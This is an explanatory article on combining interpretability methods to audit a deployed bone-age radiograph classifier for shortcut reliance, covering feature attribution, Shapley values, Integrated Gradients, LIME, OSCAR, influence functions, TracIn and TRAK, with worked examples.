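# Combining interpretability methods in the audit of a deployed model, and weighing explanations that conflict

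## What the audit must decide and what each method can answer

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. In an audit, someone systematically examines a model and must report whether it meets stated requirements. The interpretability methods that matter most for an audit fall into four families. Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by its contribution to one output. Training-data attribution scores the training examples by their effect on an output. Concept-based methods test whether the model represents some human-level idea and whether that idea affects its outputs. Prototype methods explain an output by its similarity to typical examples. The auditor has to write one report even when these methods produce results about the same model that seem to contradict each other.

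The audit report informs sign-off, the recorded decision that a model may go into use or stay in use, with or without conditions. Someone other than the auditor often makes this decision. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that audits supply information but don't guarantee what people will do with it. An explanation is therefore worth having here only if it could change the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes this by treating an explanation as a signal about an unknown state of the world, which someone reads before choosing an action. In an audit, the unknown state might be whether the model relies on something it should not, and the actions are to keep the model, keep it with conditions, or withdraw it.

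The auditor's access limits which methods they can use. Diakopoulos describes three kinds of access. At minimum, the auditor can only feed inputs to the model and observe the outputs. The two wider kinds are access to the model's parameters and access to its surroundings, including the training data. An auditor who cannot see the training data cannot determine which examples shaped the model. Most concept-based methods need the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and a supplier who offers only a web interface does not provide them.

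### The radiograph model

The running example comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A model takes a radiograph of a child's hand and assigns it to one of five groups: infancy or toddler, pre-puberty, early or mid puberty, late puberty, and post-puberty. Radiologists routinely make this judgement from the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones, and call the result bone age. Doctors use bone age to diagnose growth disorders, follow puberty and guide growth-hormone treatment, according to *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*. Assigning a child to the wrong group could therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

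The data, from a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), comprise 12,282 training images, 1,425 validation images and 200 test images. To create a faulty model, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto the pre-puberty training radiographs and then trained the model in the ordinary way. The tag has nothing to do with a child's age, but in the altered data it reveals the label. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task is called a spurious signal, or shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes someone who knows the field.

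They also measured how far each model relied on the tag. Take radiographs without the tag that the model places in some other age group, add the tag, and count how often the answer moves to pre-puberty:

$$S = P\big(f(x_{\text{with tag}}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the group the model picks for radiograph *x*. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if this score exceeded 0.85 for a planted signal, and normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tried. The score is easy to calculate, but only for someone who already suspects the tag. The auditor in this example starts with a working model that the hospital wants to keep using, and doesn't have this score.

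The tag is also a fairly easy case, because anyone can see it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reviews work in which networks exploited imaging cues that people do not notice.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

Suppose the hospital's test images carry the tag in the same pattern as the training images. A model that relies on the tag will get the pre-puberty cases right, and so will a model that relies on bone, if it interprets bone well. The two models can earn the same score, and more data with the same pattern won't separate them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a difference between *what* a model predicts and *how* it gets there. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions without restricting how the model reaches them.

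This has also happened with data from real hospitals, where no one had planted a tag. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients purely by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled images from the first two.

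The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on National Institutes of Health images alone, both well below its pooled score. This is roughly the pattern to expect if part of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart, because knowing the hospital helps to rank patients only when they come from both. A version trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. Zech and colleagues then built cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. A tenfold difference in prevalence raised the score on the pooled test images, but the improvement did not carry over to images from Indiana. They could not say what else contributed to the bias.

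Auditors should want the model tested at another hospital. In *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026) tested five current bone-age systems, four of them certified for the European market, on hand radiographs of 306 children in Leipzig. Deeplasia, the uncertified one, erred by about half a year on average against the mean of three expert readers, and the five systems did not differ significantly across the ages that make up some 90% of clinical examinations. This is good evidence of performance on Leipzig's images but much weaker evidence about which cues the systems use, since a second hospital's images may contain the same shortcut as the first's. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found shortcuts that could persist in both internal and external data,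 and warned against relying on external testing alone.

Bone-age models are close to the running example. *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a University of Maryland test of the model that won the 2017 RSNA competition. The model did well on outside data but gave inconsistent answers, some of them clinically significant errors, when the researchers rotated the images, changed their brightness, or added the standard marker that tells a left hand from a right.

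*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes shortcut learning, including reliance on hospital-specific markers, as a still-open problem in medical imaging that large pretrained image encoders do not solve.

### What an explanation is an explanation of

For an auditor, an explanation is an account of why a model produced its output. It may be a picture, a ranked list or a number. Its faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) require a faithful explanation to identify features that influence the prediction, rather than artefacts of the explanation method. A radiologist will like a saliency map that highlights the wrist, but that approval is not evidence that the map is faithful.

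Explaining an output also differs from justifying it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes why a behaviour occurred from why it is correct. Suppose a model answers "pre-puberty" for a tagged radiograph of a child who really is pre-pubertal. A radiologist can justify that answer from the bones, but if the model took its answer from the tag, the justification doesn't explain the model's behaviour, even though it is sound. An auditor could collect many such justifications for correct outputs without finding the fault.

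Methods also differ in scope. Some, which *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls local, explain a single prediction, while others describe the model as a whole. Sign-off concerns the whole model, because it covers every radiograph the hospital will feed to it from then on, whereas a heat map over one hand explains only one prediction. Jacovi and colleagues are sceptical of the usual division, partly because people read a general rule into a local explanation whether or not anyone intended one, and partly because "explaining the model" can mean two things. One is explaining how training produced this model and not a different one, for example that the pasted tags taught it to use tags. The other is summarising how the finished model behaves over many inputs, for example that adding the tag to last year's radiographs changes most answers. An auditor needs to keep these apart, because the first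 bears on whether retraining would help and the second on how much harm the model can do in use.

### Four questions

The table shows what each family of methods offers an auditor of the radiograph model. The outputs illustrate what a model that relies on the tag might produce.

| Family | Question it answers | Typical output for the radiograph model | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
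| Feature attribution | Which parts of this input mattered? | A heat map over one radiograph, brightest on the corner with the tag | What does the model take that corner to be? |
| Training-data attribution | Which training examples produced this behaviour? | A ranked list of training radiographs, with tagged pre-puberty images at the top | Which property of those images did the model learn to use? |
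| Concept-based methods | Which concepts does the output depend on? | Scores for "hospital tag", "wrist" and other concepts against the pre-puberty class | Does the output depend on something nobody thought to name? |
| Prototypes | Which known cases does the model treat as similar? | A few typical radiographs, or patches of them, that the model places closest to this one | Would the output change without the feature they share? |

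Feature attribution can locate the tag when the heat map is right. But the map does not show what the model responds to in that bright corner, which could be the letters, the rectangle, the sharp edge or the position on the film. Saying that a feature "mattered" is also imprecise because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, not the effect of changing the feature.

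In this dataset, the tagged images are also the pre-puberty images, so the top ten training examples would be full of them whether the model had learned the tag or what pre-pubertal bones look like. The list becomes informative only alongside a case where the tag and pre-pubertal bones don't occur together, such as a tagged radiograph of a much older child.

Concept-based methods can name the feature a model relies on. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring" was one of the top concepts when a model was prompted to tell normal chest radiographs from abnormal ones. The concept covered pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. But these methods can miss a feature if the auditor doesn't test for it. An auditor of the radiograph model who tests only the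 six bone regions that Adebayo and colleagues used as clinical concepts gets scores only for those regions, and can miss the tag.

Prototypes are familiar in this field because radiologists often estimate bone age by comparing a radiograph with an atlas of representative ages, as *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment* describes. This familiarity may make prototype explanations more persuasive than they deserve to be. The model uses its own measure of similarity, and it may place two hands close together only because both radiographs contain tags. A similar case is also not necessarily an influential one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) rightly lists influential training examples and prototypes under separate user questions. A training radiograph may be nearly identical to the new one and still have had almost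 no influence on the output, because the model would have learned the same thing from hundreds of others like it.

So each family leaves a gap that another can sometimes fill. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar argument about methods that trace an output to input features, to training data and to internal components of the model. These methods use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they assign scores to, so their insights complement one another. But because they share so many techniques, agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

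### One explanation, two readings

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader takes it to answer a question it does not address. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence method returns a training image of a tiger as the explanation. Most people would take the tiger as a reason for the label and assume that the model generalised from it to the cat, perhaps because both are felines or both have stripes. If the classifier then wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore and the method returns the same tiger, the image looks like a contrast, and the reader wonders why the tiger counts as a carnivore when the lion does not. In both cases, the method doesn't show which property links the two images in the model, so the reader supplies one.

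The same thing could happen with the radiograph model and a tagged pre-puberty training image. If a reader sees this image next to a new radiograph that the model also classified as pre-puberty, they may infer that the two share bone features. If they see it next to one that the model wrongly classified as late puberty, they may look for differences between the two hands. In both cases, they would miss the tag unless they happened to look at the corner.

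The other families of methods also leave questions unanswered. A concept score for "whiskers" on a picture of a cat does not establish that the whiskers caused the score, and Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that has mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Heat maps rarely come with a statement of which question they answer, a problem that Elisha and colleagues examine closely. "Why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" have different correct maps. For an age-group model, the second kind of question is often the clinically interesting one, since the difficult cases lie between neighbouring groups.

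Jacovi and colleagues argue from constructed examples and psychological research on how people explain behaviour, so their analysis shows how misreadings can arise but not how often auditors make them. The risk probably grows as a finding passes from one reader to another. *GFGE* (2026) points out that a developer, a domain expert and an affected person ask different questions about the same system, and all three may read an audit report. Writing the question beside every output is an easy precaution.

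As a remedy, they propose letting the reader test the explanation. They count an explanation as successful if further observations of the model do not contradict what the reader has come to believe about it, and they consider faithfulness helpful for this but not strictly necessary. This standard is too weak for sign-off unless the auditor chooses the further observations with some care. Someone who believes that the model uses the wrist, and checks this only on radiographs where the tag and the bones point to the same age group, may never find a contradiction.

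## Feature attribution: which parts of the input mattered

Most feature-attribution methods need an input, one output score to explain, a baseline, and a way to probe the model. For the radiograph model, the input is one hand radiograph, and the score might be the number the model assigns to "pre-puberty" before it picks a group. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that the method compares with the radiograph, such as a black image or a sample of the training set. Some methods probe the model only by querying it with altered inputs. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, and need access to the model's parameters to compute them. The method gives each feature a number, which is positive if the feature raised the score relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. For images, software usually draws these numbers as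 a heat map.

The gradient alone would take the least computation, but it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at *x* = 0. If the tag has already pushed a radiograph model's probability of "pre-puberty" close to 1, the gradient at the tag could be near zero for the same reason.

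Covering the tag with a grey patch and querying the model again avoids that problem. But if the model would reach the same answer from either the tag or the bones alone, covering only one of them changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

### Shapley values and what it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values deal with this redundancy by considering features in every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order and noting how much the score changes when feature *i* appears. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

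$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is the set revealed before *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. An exact calculation needs *v* for all 2^*d* subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, therefore blocks out groups of pixels in images and approximates the Shapley values.

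The formula does not define *v(S)*. A network cannot take a radiograph with missing pixels, so something has to fill the gaps. The marginal approach keeps the known features and draws the others from the baseline data without regard to the known ones. The conditional approach draws the others only from cases that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

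(Some papers call these interventional and observational.) They can disagree even on a very small model. Let *f* = *x*₁, so the model ignores *x*₂, and suppose *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data and both have mean zero. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where *x*₂ alone is known. The marginal approach then averages over all values of *x*₁, which gives 0, whereas the conditional approach uses only the value that occurs with *x*₂ = 1, namely *x*₁ = 1, which gives 1. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Under the marginal definition, *x*₁ adds 1 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional definition,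 whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so they are (1/2, 1/2).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a version of this example with binary features to argue that conditional values are the wrong choice because they credit a feature the model never uses. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also prefers marginal values on causal grounds. However, *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, argues against marginal values because they require running the model on implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical relevance.

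Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and their experiments support this. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, which suits an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. That ranking suits a biologist who wants to learn about the genes and cares little about the particular model.

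An auditor is usually in the applicant's position. Let *x*₁ stand for the bones and *x*₂ for the tag, at a hospital where the tag always accompanies pre-pubertal bones. If a sound model reads only the bones, the tag still gets half the credit under the conditional definition. Marginal values are therefore the ones to use for checking whether the model's output depends on the tag. Conditional values measure how informative the tag is about the output, whether or not the model reads it.

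That second question matters in some audits, such as when a lender has left a protected attribute out of its model and the auditor wants to know whether decisions still follow it through correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional values still gave the index importance because it correlated with features the model did use. They acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

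### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs the plain gradient by collecting gradients along a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the earlier example of the function that flattens out, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the steep part, so the feature gets its full score of 1. The scores always add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, a property called completeness. Shapley values also have this property, but they add up to the difference between *f(x)* and the average output over the baseline data. The integral takes little compute, roughly 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, but the auditor needs access to the parameters.

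Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the smaller value that sets the output, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms, but others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes. That paper proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms, within a class of methods fixed in advance. An auditor should probably not put much weight on a supplier's claim that its method is "the" axiomatic one.

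LIME needs only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate any model near one input by a simple linear model. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, records the model's score for each altered image, and gives more weight to the images that remain closest to the original. It then fits a linear function *g* to the results by minimising

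$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where *z* is an altered image, *z′* lists which superpixels it keeps, and π is the weight for closeness. A limit on the number of superpixels with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how such an explanation can expose a fault that isn't visible in a test score. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a text version of the hospital tag, and it is easy to recognise because readers already know what the listed words mean.

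### The choices behind a score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices that define a method of this kind.

| Choice | Question it settles | Example for the radiograph model |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Fill the corner from any radiograph, or only from radiographs of similar hands |
| Reference (baseline) | Compared with what? | A black image, an average radiograph, or the same hand without the tag |
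| Path | Through which intermediate inputs? | Fade in from black, or sharpen gradually from a blurred copy |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | How many patches LIME greys out, and how it weights the results |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | How each layer divides its share of the score among the units feeding it |

No single method involves all five. LIME, for instance, has no path, and conservation rules matter only for methods that pass a score backwards layer by layer. The auditor also has to choose the output to explain and what counts as a feature: a pixel, a patch or the whole tag. Together, these choices are the explanation's specification. Two heat maps with different specifications measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking the specifications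 before treating a disagreement as real.

In the radiograph audit, the choice of baseline can hide the tag's influence. Sarpong and Commey work through the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives *x*₁ a score of 0 and *x*₂ a score of 1. If *x*₁ is the tag and *x*₂ is a feature of the bones, an auditor who compares a tagged radiograph with tagged baselines will find that the tag contributed nothing, even if the model's output depends on it. With a black baseline, the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) is zero for every black pixel, so any black part of the tag gets a score of zero regardless of how the model uses it.

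Filling in absent features also produces inputs that no hospital would see, such as a toddler's wrist attached to a teenager's fingers, or a hand with a grey square over the corner. If the score drops, the cause may be the strange image rather than the missing feature. Conditional values avoid most such images, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they require a further model of how the features are related. For radiographs, that model would have to generate plausible hands, and it would need checking too. A dishonest supplier could also train its model to behave well on the artificial inputs and badly on real patients.

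### An impossibility result

Suppose the auditor has chosen all this carefully and gets a score near zero for the tag. It would be natural to conclude that the model ignores the tag. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unsafe in general. Their theorem concerns someone who wants to tell apart two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near a given input, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". It has these conditions:

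- The method is complete, and it is linear in the sense that when a model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
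- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of feature values that the question is about.

Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of correctly identifying a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is the probability of correctly identifying one that doesn't, each for the worst-case model in the class. Their sum can't exceed 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The proof works because the score also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the input. Changing the model there can give the score any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

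People draw this unsafe inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary networks, since a worst-case theorem does not show that they fail there. The experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are probably too pessimistic for a case like the hospital tag. The experiments treated single pixels as features and changed each by up to a tenth of its range, whereas a tag covers many pixels and the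 auditor wants to know what happens when it is removed completely.

An auditor can test whether particular features matter by querying the model directly many times. For example, if a watermark appears in ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

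More simply, the auditor of the radiograph model can treat the whole tag as one feature and use the same radiograph without the tag as the baseline. Since only the tag differs between the two images, completeness means its score must equal the change in output when it is removed. The theorem is no longer an obstacle, because the baseline is now the case the auditor is asking about. But the attribution is now just a before-and-after comparison, and like Adebayo and colleagues' score, it requires the auditor to suspect the tag already. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason to score groups of features together. It proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions when they contain one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed there.

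Heat maps are best used to choose regions of the input to test, starting with the bright ones. Dark regions may still matter, so a dark region on the map is a poor reason to skip testing it.

### From single heat maps to a whole dataset

Looking through hundreds of heat maps by eye is slow and invites selective reading. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a procedure called OSCAR that turns the maps into a statistical test. It looks for shortcuts linked to a known attribute of the patients, such as sex, and compares three models:

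- the test model, which is the one under audit;
- a baseline model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated;
- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself.

After training the two comparison models, the auditor computes a heat map for every test image under all three. The next step is to divide each map into regions, rank the regions by their average score, and take each region's median rank across the images. This gives one profile *R* per model. The main statistic is a partial correlation:

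$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(R_{\text{test}} - \hat R_{\text{test}},\; R_{\text{attribute}} - \hat R_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

The hats mark the predictions of a linear regression on the baseline model's profile. A high value means that the test model and the attribute model depend on the same regions more than the ordinary task explains. Finally, OSCAR maps how much each region contributed to the correlation.

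Achara and colleagues tried this on models that predict hair colour from photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs from chest radiographs, and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The attribute was gender for the faces and sex for the other two. They skewed the training data heavily, and in the face and chest sets only 50 of 10,000 images went against the association between label and attribute. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chests and 0.89 for brains. As they added images that went against the association, up to 40% of the training set, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for chests. So the partial correlation falls as the shortcut weakens, at least where the researchers created the shortcut themselves.

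It also detects whether the model relies on the attribute, which is different from whether the model stores it. In one of the chest networks, a simple classifier could predict sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.924 when the training data were skewed and 0.909 when they were balanced. The balanced model had almost as much information about sex but relied on it far less.

To check that the regions mattered, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the shortcut regions on the model's predictions and strengthened that of the regions linked to the task. They then measured accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the model handled worst. For one face network, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. On chest radiographs, it rose only from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other. Achara and colleagues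 suggest that the cues to sex may be spread widely over the radiograph, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that the fluid also varies in position.

For the radiograph model, the attribute would be the hospital. The hands would have to lie in roughly the same position in every image, and the auditor would need the training data, a record of which hospital each image came from, and the means to train two more models. If every radiograph of a pre-pubertal child has the tag and no other radiograph does, the auditor would also have to find or make tagged radiographs of older children and untagged ones of pre-pubertal children to build the balanced training set. An auditor who can make those images by editing can test the model more directly by showing them to it. OSCAR is more useful when the auditor suspects that the model relies on differences between hospitals but doesn't know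 which visible or invisible cue it uses.

### Signals with no location

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no superpixel's presence or absence accounts for the tone. Similarly, a radiography model could learn to associate blur with pre-pubertal patients if one hospital's machine produces slightly blurred images and most of its patients are pre-pubertal. Greying out one patch would leave the blur everywhere else. Filling the patch with a blurred copy, a common way to remove detail, would add the cue the model relies on.

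The resulting heat map could well mislead the auditor. Blur alters pixel values most along sharp edges, which in a hand radiograph are largely the edges of bones. A model that depends on blur might therefore produce maps that highlight the finger joints and the wrist, where a radiologist would hope to see highlights. Averaging such maps over a thousand patients would make the pattern look more convincing. The auditor can still test whether the model depends on blur by changing the whole image, for example by repeating Adebayo and colleagues' test with a slight blur in place of the tag.

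## Training-data attribution: which examples produced the behaviour

Feature attribution describes the finished model. To learn how the model came to rely on a tag or on blur, the auditor has to work out how it would behave if some of the training examples had been missing.

Suppose the case to explain is a tagged radiograph *x* of a teenager, which the model places in pre-puberty. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, *L*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a given answer. Here that answer is "pre-puberty", because this is the output to explain. The effect of one training example *z* is then

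$$\Delta(z) = L(x;\,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(x;\,\hat\theta)$$

where θ̂ stands for the model's parameters and θ̂₋z for the parameters after training again without *z*. A positive value means that *z* supported the answer, since the loss would be higher without it. The same definition works for a group of examples, such as all the images from one hospital. Groups are often what people want to know about. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers, and found a general preference for group attribution over scores for single examples.

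Computing this directly for every example would require training the radiograph model 12,282 more times. Nearly all the methods in this family are attempts to avoid that retraining.

### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a formula from robust statistics that estimates the effect from the trained model alone:

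$$\Delta(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(*z*) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss on *z* fastest. Training on *z* holds them back, so without *z* they drift that way.
- *H*, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist movement in each direction. Its inverse makes the drift large where there is little resistance.
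- ∇L(*x*) converts this drift into a change in the loss on the radiograph being explained.
- 1/*n* is the share of the training loss that each of the *n* examples carries.

The formula did very well on a hospital dataset that Koh and Liang had deliberately skewed. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted, and Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not. Because three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times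 as influential as the next most influential patient.

This was a favourable case. The loss of a regularised logistic regression has a single lowest point that training can reach, as the formula assumes. The influence was also concentrated in only four children. A deep network that learned a tag from an entire class of radiographs has neither advantage.

### TracIn and TRAK

Inverting the Hessian is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters, and even approximating it is laborious. TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without it by following the training run. Each time training uses *z*, the parameters move slightly and the loss on *x* rises or falls. TracIn adds up these changes. Since storing every step is impractical, the usual version relies on *k* checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters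 saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta_i)$$

Here θᵢ is a checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size at that checkpoint. The product is positive when a step that reduces the loss on *z* also reduces the loss on *x*.

TracIn estimates how much *z* contributed to the actual training run, whereas leave-one-out scores measure how the model would change if it were trained without *z*. The difference matters when the data contain near copies. Two almost identical radiographs would both have leave-one-out scores close to zero, because each makes the other redundant, but TracIn counts the contributions of both.

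TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, goes back to estimating the effect of removal. It has five steps:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, which turns the problem into a logistic regression on gradients.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, since it has one entry per parameter.
3. Apply a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
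4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these shortcuts mathematically. The linear approximation adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can hide the influential examples.

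### Scoring the estimates against retraining

The usual test of such a method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues defined in its current form. The tester trains new models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output for *x*. The tester then predicts each output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that model's subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs. It is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

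As a small invented example, take four training radiographs. A and B are tagged pre-puberty images, C is an untagged one, and D shows an older child. A method gives them scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2 for the output "pre-puberty". Training on each possible pair gives:

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 5 | 2.9 |
| B and C | 4 | 2.8 |
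| A and D | 2 | 1.9 |
| B and D | 1 | 1.6 |
| C and D | −1 | 0.2 |

The rank correlation is 0.83. The method's only mistake is to put A and B first. Both teach the model the tag, so adding B to A has little further effect, but a method that sums its scores counts B in full. Real tests are much larger. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the results for each half to reduce random variation.

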